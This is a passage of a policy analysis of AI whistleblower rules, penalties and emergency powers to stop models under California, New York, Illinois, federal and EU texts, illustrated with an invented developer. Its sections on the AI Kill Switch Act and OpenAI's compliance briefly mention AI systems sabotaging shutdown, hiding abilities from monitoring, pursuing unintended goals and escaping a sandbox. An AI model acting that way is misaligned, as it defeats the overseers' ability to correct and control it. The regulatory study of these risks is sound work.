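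The developer may not make or enforce any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. It also may not sign a contract that prevents the employee from making a report under section 1102.5. A clause like the one in OpenAI's old exit agreements would therefore be invalid to the extent that it stopped a covered employee from writing to the attorney general. The chapter does not prohibit agreements not to criticise the company publicly.

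Developers must tell covered employees about these rights. They can display a notice at every workplace, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or send each covered employee a written notice once a year and get an acknowledgement. A company that chooses the yearly notice has to decide who is covered. Its mailing list is then useful evidence, because the company would find it awkward to argue in court that someone on it was not a covered employee. An employee of such a company who never received a notice at least knows that she should get legal advice before reporting a danger.

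### The anonymous channel

Large frontier developers must provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can anonymously report a danger or a violation. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates on its investigation and response. It must also share the reports and responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, excluding anyone the report accuses.

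The rule on directors could change how a company handles a complaint. According to a New York Times report that Lau and colleagues summarise, OpenAI executives dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing to keep releases on schedule. If a covered employee submits such a warning through the anonymous channel, the directors have to see it within about three months, even if every manager below them has rejected it. A warning in a meeting or a chat message does not trigger this duty.

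The author of an anonymous report is easier to identify when few people know the facts. If 40 employees can use the channel but only four knew that a particular test had failed, the company can narrow the suspects to four from a report describing the test, and the writing style may narrow them further. The act does not prohibit the company from trying to identify the author. It also lets the company decide who runs the channel, which could be an in-house legal team whose duty is to protect the company. The Institute suggests that the act should have been more specific about what makes a channel reasonable.

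An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, meaning she honestly believes what she reports, but she needs reasonable cause for that belief to sue over retaliation. An employee whose fear is honest but poorly founded can therefore use the channel as the law intends, lose her anonymity, and have no claim under the chapter if the company punishes her.

### Proving retaliation

Employers rarely write down that they fired someone for a report, so the burden of proof often decides these cases. Under SB 53, the employee must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the employer's action, even if it wasn't the main reason. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons.

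For example, an evaluator might report a skipped test on 3 May and lose her job on 20 May. The timing and an angry email from her manager would probably satisfy the first step. The company may well win if it has a budget from March that eliminates her post, but probably not if it has only a performance review written on 15 May.

Trials can take years, so the chapter lets the employee ask for an injunction at the start. The injunction might order the company to keep her in her job. A judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and must consider whether the case is discouraging other covered employees from speaking up. An appeal does not suspend the injunction. The company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

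The state's penalty for retaliation is small, so the main deterrent is the employee's own lawsuit. Labor Code fines for retaliation are capped at $10,000 per violation, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue earns in less than 11 minutes. A developer that breaks its framework, by comparison, risks a penalty of up to $1 million. An employee who wins her suit can recover her legal fees. The chapter adds its remedies to those available under other laws, and the Institute expects a successful employee to be entitled to damages.

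### Illinois, New York and the vetoed bill

According to the legislative summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois bill also includes protections and internal reporting processes for covered employees, and amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to prohibit retaliation for good-faith disclosures of violations of SB 315.

According to the same summary, SB 315 creates no private right of action, but an employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a violation of it can probably sue under the Whistleblower Act, which has its own provision for employee lawsuits. Since 2025 the Whistleblower Act has also protected good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. Illinois employees may therefore get more protection from the Whistleblower Act than from SB 315.

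New York's RAISE Act, as amended, has no whistleblower provision. Early drafts had a section on employees, but legislators removed it before passing the bill in June 2025. Staff in New York instead rely on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which also covers contractors and former employees, and protects people who report dangers even when no law is broken. From January 2027, it will also protect those who report violations of the RAISE Act. New York therefore protects more people than California does and sets a lower threshold for harm. However, section 740 is a general employment law and does not require the anonymous reporting channel, monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors that California requires.

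SB 1047 would have gone further than any of the three. It counted corporate officers as employees, along with contractors, subcontractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk of critical harm. They could have told the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about any AI model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the developer had broken no law. The attorney general could also have published a complaint if that served the public interest. SB 53 kept SB 1047's anonymous reporting channel and monthly updates but dropped its coverage of contractors.

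### The federal bill

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) covers employees and independent contractors, including former ones. It has no computing or revenue threshold. Its definition of artificial intelligence is broad enough to include most machine learning, apart from common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as word processors. It would protect reports of three things:

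- a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology at or near the state of the art;
- a violation of federal law connected with the development, deployment or use of AI;
- a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

The first item would cover the engineer who found the factory password, without requiring the engineer to estimate possible deaths. The third resembles the standard in New York's law. Sayidali and colleagues note that federal law has used the phrase for decades to protect government employees, and that courts have not required those employees to wait for a catastrophe. They call the bill the strongest proposal so far.

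The federal bill does not protect an employee who reports only that a developer broke its published framework, which is where the state laws are strongest. The bill covers violations of federal law, but there is no federal frontier law yet, so she is reporting a breach of state law. To be protected under the bill, she would have to explain why the breach left a specific danger unaddressed.

An employee could report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem. If her employer retaliated, she would first complain to the Department of Labor. If the department reached no final decision within 180 days, and she had not caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue in federal court and ask for a jury. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay with interest, and damages that cover legal costs. An employee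 with a salary of $400,000 who was out of work for 18 months would receive $1.2 million for lost pay, before interest.

An employee must first complain to the department, and the bill applies the procedures of an aviation whistleblower law that allows only 90 days to do so. On that reading, an employee fired on 1 March must complain by 30 May. If she files that day and the department does not decide, she can go to court from late November. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) gives the time limit as six years, but that is one of several limits on the later court action, which must also begin within three years of the employee learning the relevant facts. An employee who relied on the six-year figure could miss the 90-day deadline and lose her claim.

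The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would stop employers from using a contract to take these rights away, or from forcing an employee into private arbitration before she used them. SB 53 does not ban arbitration clauses. *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), describes the bill as part of a long line of laws in which Congress has protected whistleblowers one industry at a time.

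The Senate version began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Senator Grassley's office. In June 2026 Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali and colleagues describe the amendment's coverage of contractors as an improvement, but the original bill already covered them. At the start of December lawmakers were still negotiating what to attach to the defence bill, according to Lau and colleagues.

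Legal 500 reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that skips committee and debate but that any senator can stop by objecting. The attempt failed. Lau and colleagues write that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September, and Grassley's may have been one of them. His bill was still pending in November.

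The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 discussion draft, also had whistleblower protections, but they do not seem to have carried over to the FRONTIER Act. Saxena's list of that bill's main duties includes nothing for employees. The sponsors had divided the draft by committee, and employment law normally belongs to the House Education and Workforce Committee, which already has the House version of Grassley's bill. If the FRONTIER Act passed alone, developers would have to send the federal government reports about their models, but their employees would have no new federal protection for revealing that a report was false.

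### The European rule

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive has covered violations of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It protects employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants, suppliers' staff, and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. The Institute notes that SB 53 has no equivalent protection for relatives, although many couples in the San Francisco area both work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public in some circumstances, for example if they reported to the authorities and nobody took appropriate action in time, or if they have reasonable grounds to fear an imminent danger to the public. Like section 1102.5, it covers breaches of law but not dangers as such. Because it takes effect through national employment laws, it helps a developer's staff in Paris more than those in San Francisco.

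### One skipped test and three reports

Larkspur, the invented developer from earlier examples, promises in its framework that outside virologists will test every model before release. In September 2028 its managers skip the test to meet a launch date, then publish a report stating that the company followed its framework. Three people know otherwise:

- a safety evaluator on the staff, who was supposed to organise the test;
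- a sales engineer, who saw the empty results folder while preparing a customer presentation;
- a self-employed virologist, whom Larkspur had hired directly to carry out the test.

All three complain to Larkspur's managers, get no answer, and then write to the state attorney general. Larkspur fires the two employees and cancels the virologist's contract. The table assumes that all three work in the state concerned and that the two bills that never became law are in force.

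| Text | Safety evaluator | Sales engineer | Outside virologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California: SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Protected by both | Protected by section 1102.5 | Not protected, unless a court treats her as an employee |
| New York: section 740 | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| Illinois: SB 315 and the Whistleblower Act | Protected | Protected | Probably not protected |
| SB 1047 | Protected | Protected | Protected |
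| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Protected if the missing test leaves a substantial and specific danger | The same | The same |

The sales engineer has a good case in California only because Larkspur broke a promise that the law makes binding. If Larkspur had removed the promise from its framework in August and published its reasons, skipping the test in September would have been legal, as long as the company's report was accurate. The sales engineer would then lose his protection in California, but the evaluator would keep hers if she had reasonable cause to believe the untested model posed a catastrophic risk. A developer that weakens its framework therefore reduces what most of its staff can safely report.

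Removing the promise would matter less under New York's law and the federal bill, which would protect all three if they could describe a substantial and specific danger, such as earlier results in which the model guided novices through most of the steps of growing a virus. Reporting only that the company skipped a test might not be specific enough.

The virologist's protection also depends on who pays her. The federal bill defines an employer as someone who pays a worker for work she provides to them, so if a testing firm hired by Larkspur pays the virologist, the firm is her employer. The firm could not punish her for reporting, but Larkspur could tell it to take her off the project, and she might have no claim against Larkspur. The firm would also be reluctant to offend a major client. Because the field has so few large clients, this gap could matter about as much as California's exclusion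 of contractors.

### Are the limits justified?

California's narrow definition of a covered employee, based on job description, seems to add little except uncertainty. Its purpose is reasonable, since the people who assess critical risks are best placed to judge them and their reports should be better informed, as the Institute acknowledges. Without the restriction, a developer with 5,000 employees might face mistaken reports from people who have misunderstood a test. But section 1102.5 already lets all of those employees report suspected violations, the requirement of reasonable cause excludes most careless reports, and the attorney general can put aside weak ones.

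The case for excluding contractors is weaker still. Red-teamers are often contractors, so excluding them removes protection from people whom developers pay to find dangers. Companies end contracts for many ordinary reasons and may fear a lawsuit each time. But a contractor, like an employee, would have to show that her report contributed to the decision, and a company that had already planned to end the contract could present that plan as evidence.

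Supporters of the high harm threshold can argue that SB 53 is a law about catastrophes. With a lower threshold, the attorney general might receive complaints about chatbots that give bad medical advice. Other laws deal with those harms, and a small office could miss a serious report among hundreds of minor ones. The Institute answers that AI risks are new and uncertain, so employees cannot calculate whether a danger will exceed 50 victims and may stay silent if the law requires them to. New York's experience should help settle this, because section 740 has had no such threshold since 2022. Until there is evidence that New York's lower standard overwhelms officials, California would do better to adopt it.

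None of the American texts offers whistleblowers a reward. The SEC pays them between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in larger cases, and evidence from health-care fraud suggests that such payments lead to more reports. But a share of the penalty would be a weak incentive under SB 53. A 30% share of the $1 million maximum would be $300,000, while Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 without signing its exit agreement, risked nearly $2 million in equity, according to Sayidali and colleagues. If a danger breaks no law, there would be no penalty to share. Rewards might also tempt employees to wait until a problem has become a punishable violation instead of helping to fix it earlier.

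Legal 500 points to one route to a large payment, though it covers few cases. The False Claims Act, the law behind the health-care payments, lets a private person sue on the government's behalf. The evaluator might have such a claim if Larkspur sold its model to a federal agency and falsely certified that virologists had tested it, but not if Larkspur sold only to private customers.

The lack of protection for public disclosure is the hardest limit to judge. If a post on X reveals a trade secret or raises a false alarm, nobody can undo the harm once millions of people have read it, which is a good reason to make confidential reports the normal route. This reason is weaker when an employee has reported an imminent danger to the attorney general and nothing has happened. That could occur because, as the Institute notes, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when the developer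 has broken no law.

The European approach handles this better because it protects public disclosure only after official reporting has failed or when waiting would be dangerous. An American version could also let employees reveal the danger but not the model's weights, training methods or successful attacks. Larkspur's evaluator could then tell the public that the company had released a model without its promised virology test, which would help people judge the risk without helping anyone build a weapon.

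## What can attorneys general do, and who can stop a model?

Under the three state laws, the official who can act on an employee's report is the state attorney general, the state's chief lawyer, who represents it in court and enforces many of its business and consumer laws. Voters elect the attorney general in California, New York and Illinois, as they do in most states. The attorney general can seek money from a large developer that hides information or breaks its promises. None of the three laws gives the attorney general or any other state official direct power to order a dangerous model off the market.

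### How a penalty case runs

Take Larkspur again. In September 2028 it skipped the virology test its framework promised, released the model anyway and reported that it had followed the framework. A case against it would probably go like this:

1. The attorney general learns of the problem, here from the safety evaluator's letter. An incident report, an Illinois audit or a journalist's comparison of two versions of a framework could also start a case.
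2. State lawyers investigate. They can usually demand documents and testimony by subpoena before they sue, and they would ask for the test records and the unredacted framework.
3. If Larkspur does not settle, the attorney general files a complaint in court that lists the alleged violations.
4. The state has to prove each violation, normally by showing that it more likely than not occurred.
5. If the state wins, the court sets a penalty up to the statutory maximum.

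The state has to show that Larkspur promised to run the test, that nobody ran it, and that the company made a false report. It does not have to prove that the model was dangerous or that anyone was hurt. Larkspur's best defence to the false report is that it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which is hard to argue if its own managers cancelled the test. The case is civil, so nobody goes to prison, and the penalty goes to the state, not to anyone the model has harmed.

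### Broken promises and actual harm

Now suppose Larkspur runs every test, reports the results honestly and releases the model with a weakness its framework permits. A terrorist exploits the weakness and kills 60 people. If Larkspur reports the incident on time, it owes no penalty under any of the three laws, because they penalise only failures to publish, report, tell the truth and keep promises. This was deliberate in California, where the State Assembly analysis called SB 53 a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency for accountability.

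The victims' families could still sue under ordinary law, such as for negligence. They would have to prove that Larkspur took too little care and that its model contributed enough to the attack, and both points are untested for AI models. A published framework might help them, since a skipped test is evidence of carelessness. But the frontier laws do not give the public a right to sue when a developer violates its framework. SB 53 reserves its penalties for the attorney general, and Illinois's law creates no private right of action. If an attorney general has too few lawyers or is politically unwilling to bring a case, nobody else can collect the penalty. Employees who suffer retaliation do have their own claims.

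SB 1047's main penalty would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a later violation. The attorney general could also have asked for damages and an injunction (a court order to do or stop doing something).

### What the penalties amount to

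Suppose Larkspur keeps the untested model, which cost $278 million in computing, on the market for 30 days before running the test. The table shows the maximum penalty for one such violation, with two other companies for comparison: one with annual revenue of exactly $500 million, the threshold in the state laws, and one with $40 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was above $40 billion in August 2026, according to The Business Times, and a later report put it much higher.

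| Law or bill | Maximum for the 30-day breach | Share of $500 million in revenue | Time to earn it at $40 billion a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, first violation | $27.8 million, if there was harm or an imminent threat | 5.6% | 6 hours |
| SB 1047, later violation | $83.4 million, on the same condition | 16.7% | 18 hours |
| Original RAISE Act, first violation | $10 million | 2% | 2 hours |
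| Original RAISE Act, later violation | $30 million | 6% | 7 hours |
| SB 53 | $1 million | 0.2% | 13 minutes |
| Amended RAISE Act and SB 315, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 13 minutes |
| Amended RAISE Act and SB 315, later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 39 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | $30 million | 6% | 7 hours |

The totals depend on how a court counts violations. Larkspur's skipped test and false report probably count as two violations. Larkspur operates in all three states, so each state could bring its own case. If each won $1 million per violation, Larkspur would pay $6 million. A state might also argue that ten skipped tests are ten violations.

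The FRONTIER Act avoids some of this uncertainty because it counts each day a violation continues as a separate violation. This rule is easy to apply when a developer has not published its framework. For a skipped test, Larkspur could argue that the violation took place only on the September day it released the model. The government would answer that the violation lasted until the test took place. The table uses the government's count. Under Larkspur's count, the maximum would be $1 million, the same as in California.

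### Would penalties of this size deter anyone?

Suppose skipping the test lets Larkspur launch four weeks early and earn an extra $20 million in profit. If there is a 25% chance that the states find out and win the full $6 million, the expected penalty is $1.5 million. Skipping the test would be profitable even if the states were certain to win the full amount. Under the FRONTIER Act, the full penalty is $30 million, so the same 25% chance gives an expected penalty of $7.5 million. Larkspur would lose money on average only if the chance of the full penalty were above two thirds.

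A penalty based on revenue would not become trivial as companies grow. The EU's AI Act sets the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the maximum is $1.2 billion. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly proposed tying penalties to global annual revenue and increasing them for repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

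Defenders of the state laws can reply that the fine is the smallest part of what a lawsuit would cost a developer. Larkspur's customers would learn from a lawsuit that it had released an untested model and lied about it. If customers responsible for 2% of its $2 billion in revenue left, it would lose $40 million a year, more than the penalty under most of the laws in the table. Publicity has changed a developer's conduct before, when OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause in its exit agreements after press reports, without any fine.

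This argument is reasonable for a violation that customers care about and can understand. It is weaker for a late incident report or a vague summary of internal risks, which few customers would notice. A company that expects to keep the skipped test secret also has little to fear from customers or courts. A larger maximum penalty would give prosecutors a better reason to spend two years on a difficult case, and whistleblowers and audits would make violations more likely to be discovered.

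An injunction could matter more than either. If Larkspur's framework forbids release before the virology test, a court that orders Larkspur to follow it could in effect take the model off the market until the test is done. SB 53's penalty clause lists only monetary penalties, but California's attorney general could probably seek such an order under the state's general law against unlawful business practices, and New York's has a general power to sue businesses that repeatedly or persistently break the law. But a court can enforce only the commitments in the framework, and Larkspur could ask the court to wait while the company changes them.

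### State and federal cases under the FRONTIER Act

The July U.S. House text would let the U.S. Attorney General sue for penalties and for an injunction to ensure compliance. State attorneys general could do the same if they opted in to receive developers' reports to the under secretary. Those who opted in would see incident reports from anywhere in the country. Today, only California, New York and Illinois can require incident reports.

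A state attorney general would have to send the federal government notice and a copy of the complaint before filing, unless that was not feasible. The U.S. Attorney General could then join the case. If the federal government brought its own case over the same violations, no state could start one while it was pending, and any state case already under way would be paused.

This spares a developer from fighting 20 identical lawsuits. It also gives a federal administration that dislikes AI regulation a way to protect a developer. Suppose Illinois sues Larkspur for $30 million, and the Justice Department then files its own case and settles for $200,000. Illinois could resume its case only if the federal case ended "without a binding resolution on the merits". Larkspur would argue that the settlement was binding, and the bill does not require a court to check whether the amount was adequate.

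### Emergency orders

Penalties come after a violation, and a court may need months to grant even an injunction. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Trahan, one of the bill's two lead sponsors, gave this reason for wanting federal powers after the summer's AI break-ins: "We can't run AI safety on the honor system" (quoted by CFO Dive).

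The procedure has two stages. The Secretary can issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgement. The developer must first get a chance to respond and fix the problem, unless the danger is too close to wait. A final order needs a written finding with facts and reasons. If the Secretary serves Larkspur with a provisional order on 1 October 2028, the latest dates are:

| Step | Time limit | Latest date |
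| --- | --- | --- |
| The Secretary sends the order to Congress | 3 days | 4 October |
| Larkspur applies for a hearing | 10 days | 11 October |
| The Secretary decides after the hearing | 30 days from the application | 10 November |
| The provisional order lapses | 45 days from service | 15 November |
| A final order issued on 15 November lapses | 90 days | 13 February 2029 |

The model could therefore be unavailable for 135 days before the Secretary had to make a new finding, and there is no limit on the number of renewals. The Secretary must lift an order once its conditions are met or the danger has passed.

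Larkspur could challenge the provisional order in court only by claiming that the law itself was unconstitutional. The Secretary, or an officer the Secretary chose, would hold the hearing, although the Secretary would have the burden of proof. Larkspur could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not just because the judge would have decided differently. Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

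*Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the bill for letting officials see a lot but act only on large events. The definitions may be looser than that. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, which describes the timing of the risk rather than the harm. If a model has a material chance of contributing to an attack in three years, the risk is arguably present today. A court might well read "imminent" more strictly, but the Secretary would have 45 days before any court could do so.

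A mistaken 45-day suspension could cost Larkspur about $247 million in sales if all of its $2 billion in annual revenue came from the model. Suppose the Secretary sees a 2% chance that the model contributes to a $10 billion epidemic during those 45 days, an expected loss of $200 million. A full suspension is hard to justify on those figures alone. But an order can be limited to some uses or customers. Blocking only the model's answers on virology might cost Larkspur 5% of its sales over the same period, or about $12 million, and remove most of the danger.

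The section would also limit the government. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, federal officials could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through this section. The bill's text applies this limit to the President by name. The federal government already has other ways to stop a model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export restrictions forced Anthropic to halt access to two models on 12 June 2026, and that the company restored access on 1 July, the day after the government lifted the restrictions. Under the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic could have challenged those restrictions in court if the government had imposed them because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If officials had given a different reason, such as keeping technology from a foreign power, the limit might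 not have applied.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill would require tests, safety plans, public reports and outside evaluations, and would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Its most disputed part is the procedure for stopping a model.

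Commerce would have to ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington for an order rather than issue one itself, and every other agency would be barred from suspending a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, meet the same threshold of harm as in the state laws, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Chemical and nuclear weapons, which the FRONTIER Act covers, are not on that list.

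The October draft is narrower than the plan it came from. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for government authority to "block or deter dangerous deployments", and the accompanying framework applied this to models with a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A significant risk need not be imminent. Larkspur's model might meet the June standard as soon as its virology test results came in, but under the October draft a judge might ask for evidence that someone was about to use the model.

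The criticism came mainly from people who want strict rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Shakeel Hashim of the newsletter Transformer considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act because evaluators would need no licence and models would be much harder to block. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also thought it weaker than the FRONTIER Act, but called it "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier laboratories had done. Anthropic admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, but did not promise to change the court procedure.

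Anthropic has an interest in the result because its models would be among the first that the government could stop. It had also just lost access to two of them for nearly three weeks, some months after the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon, so it has good reason to want a judge between itself and the executive branch. Its critics also suspect a commercial motive for its stricter proposals. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that people would accuse the company of using tough rules to lock in its dominance.

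The argument for having a judge decide can be right whatever the motive for making it. A cabinet secretary answers to the president, who may have friends and enemies in the AI industry, while a federal judge has life tenure. A judge can also grant a temporary order within hours. But the model stays available until Commerce persuades a judge, who may know nothing about virology, that a disaster is near. OpenAI's June proposal would do less than either text. Its government evaluator could not block a release (Khan 2026, *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*).

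### The AI Kill Switch Act

The two House bills would stop models on different grounds. The FRONTIER Act requires a risk, while the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) requires an incident that has already happened outside structured testing. Any of these would count:

- a system sabotages an instruction to shut it down;
- it conceals its abilities or actions from monitoring;
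- it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend;
- it does something unintended that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could then order the company to slow the system, disable some of its abilities, cut off users or shut it down. The response would have to be proportionate. Companies would have to be able to do all this at any time, which is the "kill switch" in the bill's title. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could not shut down a system themselves and would have no access to the developer's servers.

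A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington, but the order would stay in force in the meantime, and the bill sets no expiration date for it. The maximum penalty is $20 million a day for defying an order and $2 million for other violations, so a company that defied an order for 30 days could owe $600 million.

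The bills differ widely in when they would let the government act on Larkspur's model. When tests in May show that the model can help novices grow a virus, Homeland Security could not act, because there has been no incident and nobody outside the company has the model, but the Commerce Secretary could restrict even its internal use. If the released model later hides a harmless action from Larkspur's monitoring, Homeland Security could act at once, while Commerce would first have to connect the deception to an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would also apply only if Larkspur earned at least $500 million a year from the model itself.

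Ted Lieu, one of the bill's two sponsors, told CNBC that Congress should pass it in 2026 because advanced models were already breaking into other companies (Rep. Ted Lieu (2026)). Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that officials could use it fast enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he also warns of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies meet the government's standard and then stop competing to be safer.

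His first point is persuasive for an attack that lasts minutes, because the Secretary must consult two other officials before issuing an order. It is less persuasive for a system that keeps misbehaving for days while its owner hesitates to give up the revenue. The false baseline is a problem for any minimum standard, but this one covers only the ability to shut a system down, so a developer could hardly present compliance to customers as proof that its model is safe.

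### The Senate talks, and a judge's place in the procedure

Senate negotiators also considered letting the federal government block the release of models judged unsafe. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a company could have challenged the decision in federal court, but that the extent of the power was unsettled. The negotiators had different priorities. Ted Cruz spoke of biological and nuclear threats, while Amy Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. In September, Semafor reported a view that this was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027. The talks stalled later that month with no bill text published.

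| Proposal | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts | First review by a court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | An imminent catastrophic risk | 45 days, then 90 days, renewable | After the final order |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | An imminent risk from one of three sources | Not reported | Before any order |
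| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident outside testing | No limit in the bill | After the order, which stays in force |
| Senate talks | Not settled | That the model is unsafe | Not settled | After the decision |

Letting an official stop a model risks shutting down a safe one for bad reasons, while waiting for a judge risks leaving a dangerous one running. The second mistake can be irreversible, so an official should be able to act first. But 45 days is a long time to leave a company without access to a court, especially when the same official appoints the hearing officer. Congress could keep the FRONTIER Act's provisional order but have it lapse after about ten days unless a judge extended it. Commerce could then stop Larkspur's model the same afternoon, but to keep the order in force it would have to show its evidence to a judge, whom the president cannot dismiss.

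## What does the first year of California's law show?

SB 53 relies on published frameworks, confidential reports and lawsuits by the attorney general. California has no emergency power like the ones Congress is considering. In 2026, the law's first year in force, a watchdog group twice accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, but under older laws. By early December, no case seeking penalties under SB 53 had become public. That is weak evidence of compliance, because the attorney general can investigate without announcing it and most of what developers send the state is confidential.

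### What developers published

A large developer must put its framework on its own website but does not have to file it with the state, so California has no official list of who has complied. In SB 53's findings, the legislature wrote that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all reported consistently or in enough detail.

OpenAI's record has drawn the most attention. It released a system card with each major model, and in May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this framework as the policy document that SB 53 requires. The law had been in force since January, and until May the obvious candidate for the required document was OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an older policy on dangerous capabilities. If that policy served as the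 required framework, OpenAI had to follow the commitments in it. If no document did, OpenAI went four months without a framework, which would itself be a violation.

According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the Future of Life Institute found in its latest safety index that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. SB 53 allows such changes if the developer publishes the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days, so a weaker promise is not necessarily a violation.

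### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework. Within days the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53.

*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) sets out the watchdog's argument. The Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cyber risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had applied these safeguards before the release. OpenAI's system card for the model describes other protections, such as letting users choose which websites the agent can reach, but those address different risks.

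OpenAI replied that it needed the extra safeguards only if high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from indirect tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and pointed to a clarification in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

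A court would first have to decide what the framework meant. OpenAI's good faith might not help it much, because SB 53 excuses false statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception for breaking a framework. An honest misreading could still reduce the penalty, which depends on the violation's severity.

If OpenAI's reading is right, the dispute is over whether the model was autonomous enough to need the safeguards. OpenAI told Nolan that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. The Midas Project noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Prosecutors will find it hard to enforce a promise that depends on an ability nobody can measure well.

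OpenAI could have avoided most of this by amending the framework before the release. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, called the alleged breach "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets a company choose its own plan and change it as needed. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the law but could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has not announced any action over the release.

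### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project's second analysis, in September, is easier to check. In the May framework, OpenAI undertook to assess each new model for four kinds of risk and to assign it a tier from one to three for each:

- offensive cyber capabilities;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- harmful manipulation;
- loss of control.

Forlini reports that the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contain no such tiers. OpenAI again said it was confident it complied with SB 53. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with particular regulations.

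That reply is somewhat persuasive for cyber risk. OpenAI assessed Astra under the Preparedness Framework and rated its cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level, so readers learn at least as much as they would have from a tier. But according to the Midas Project, the framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's agents had just demonstrated.

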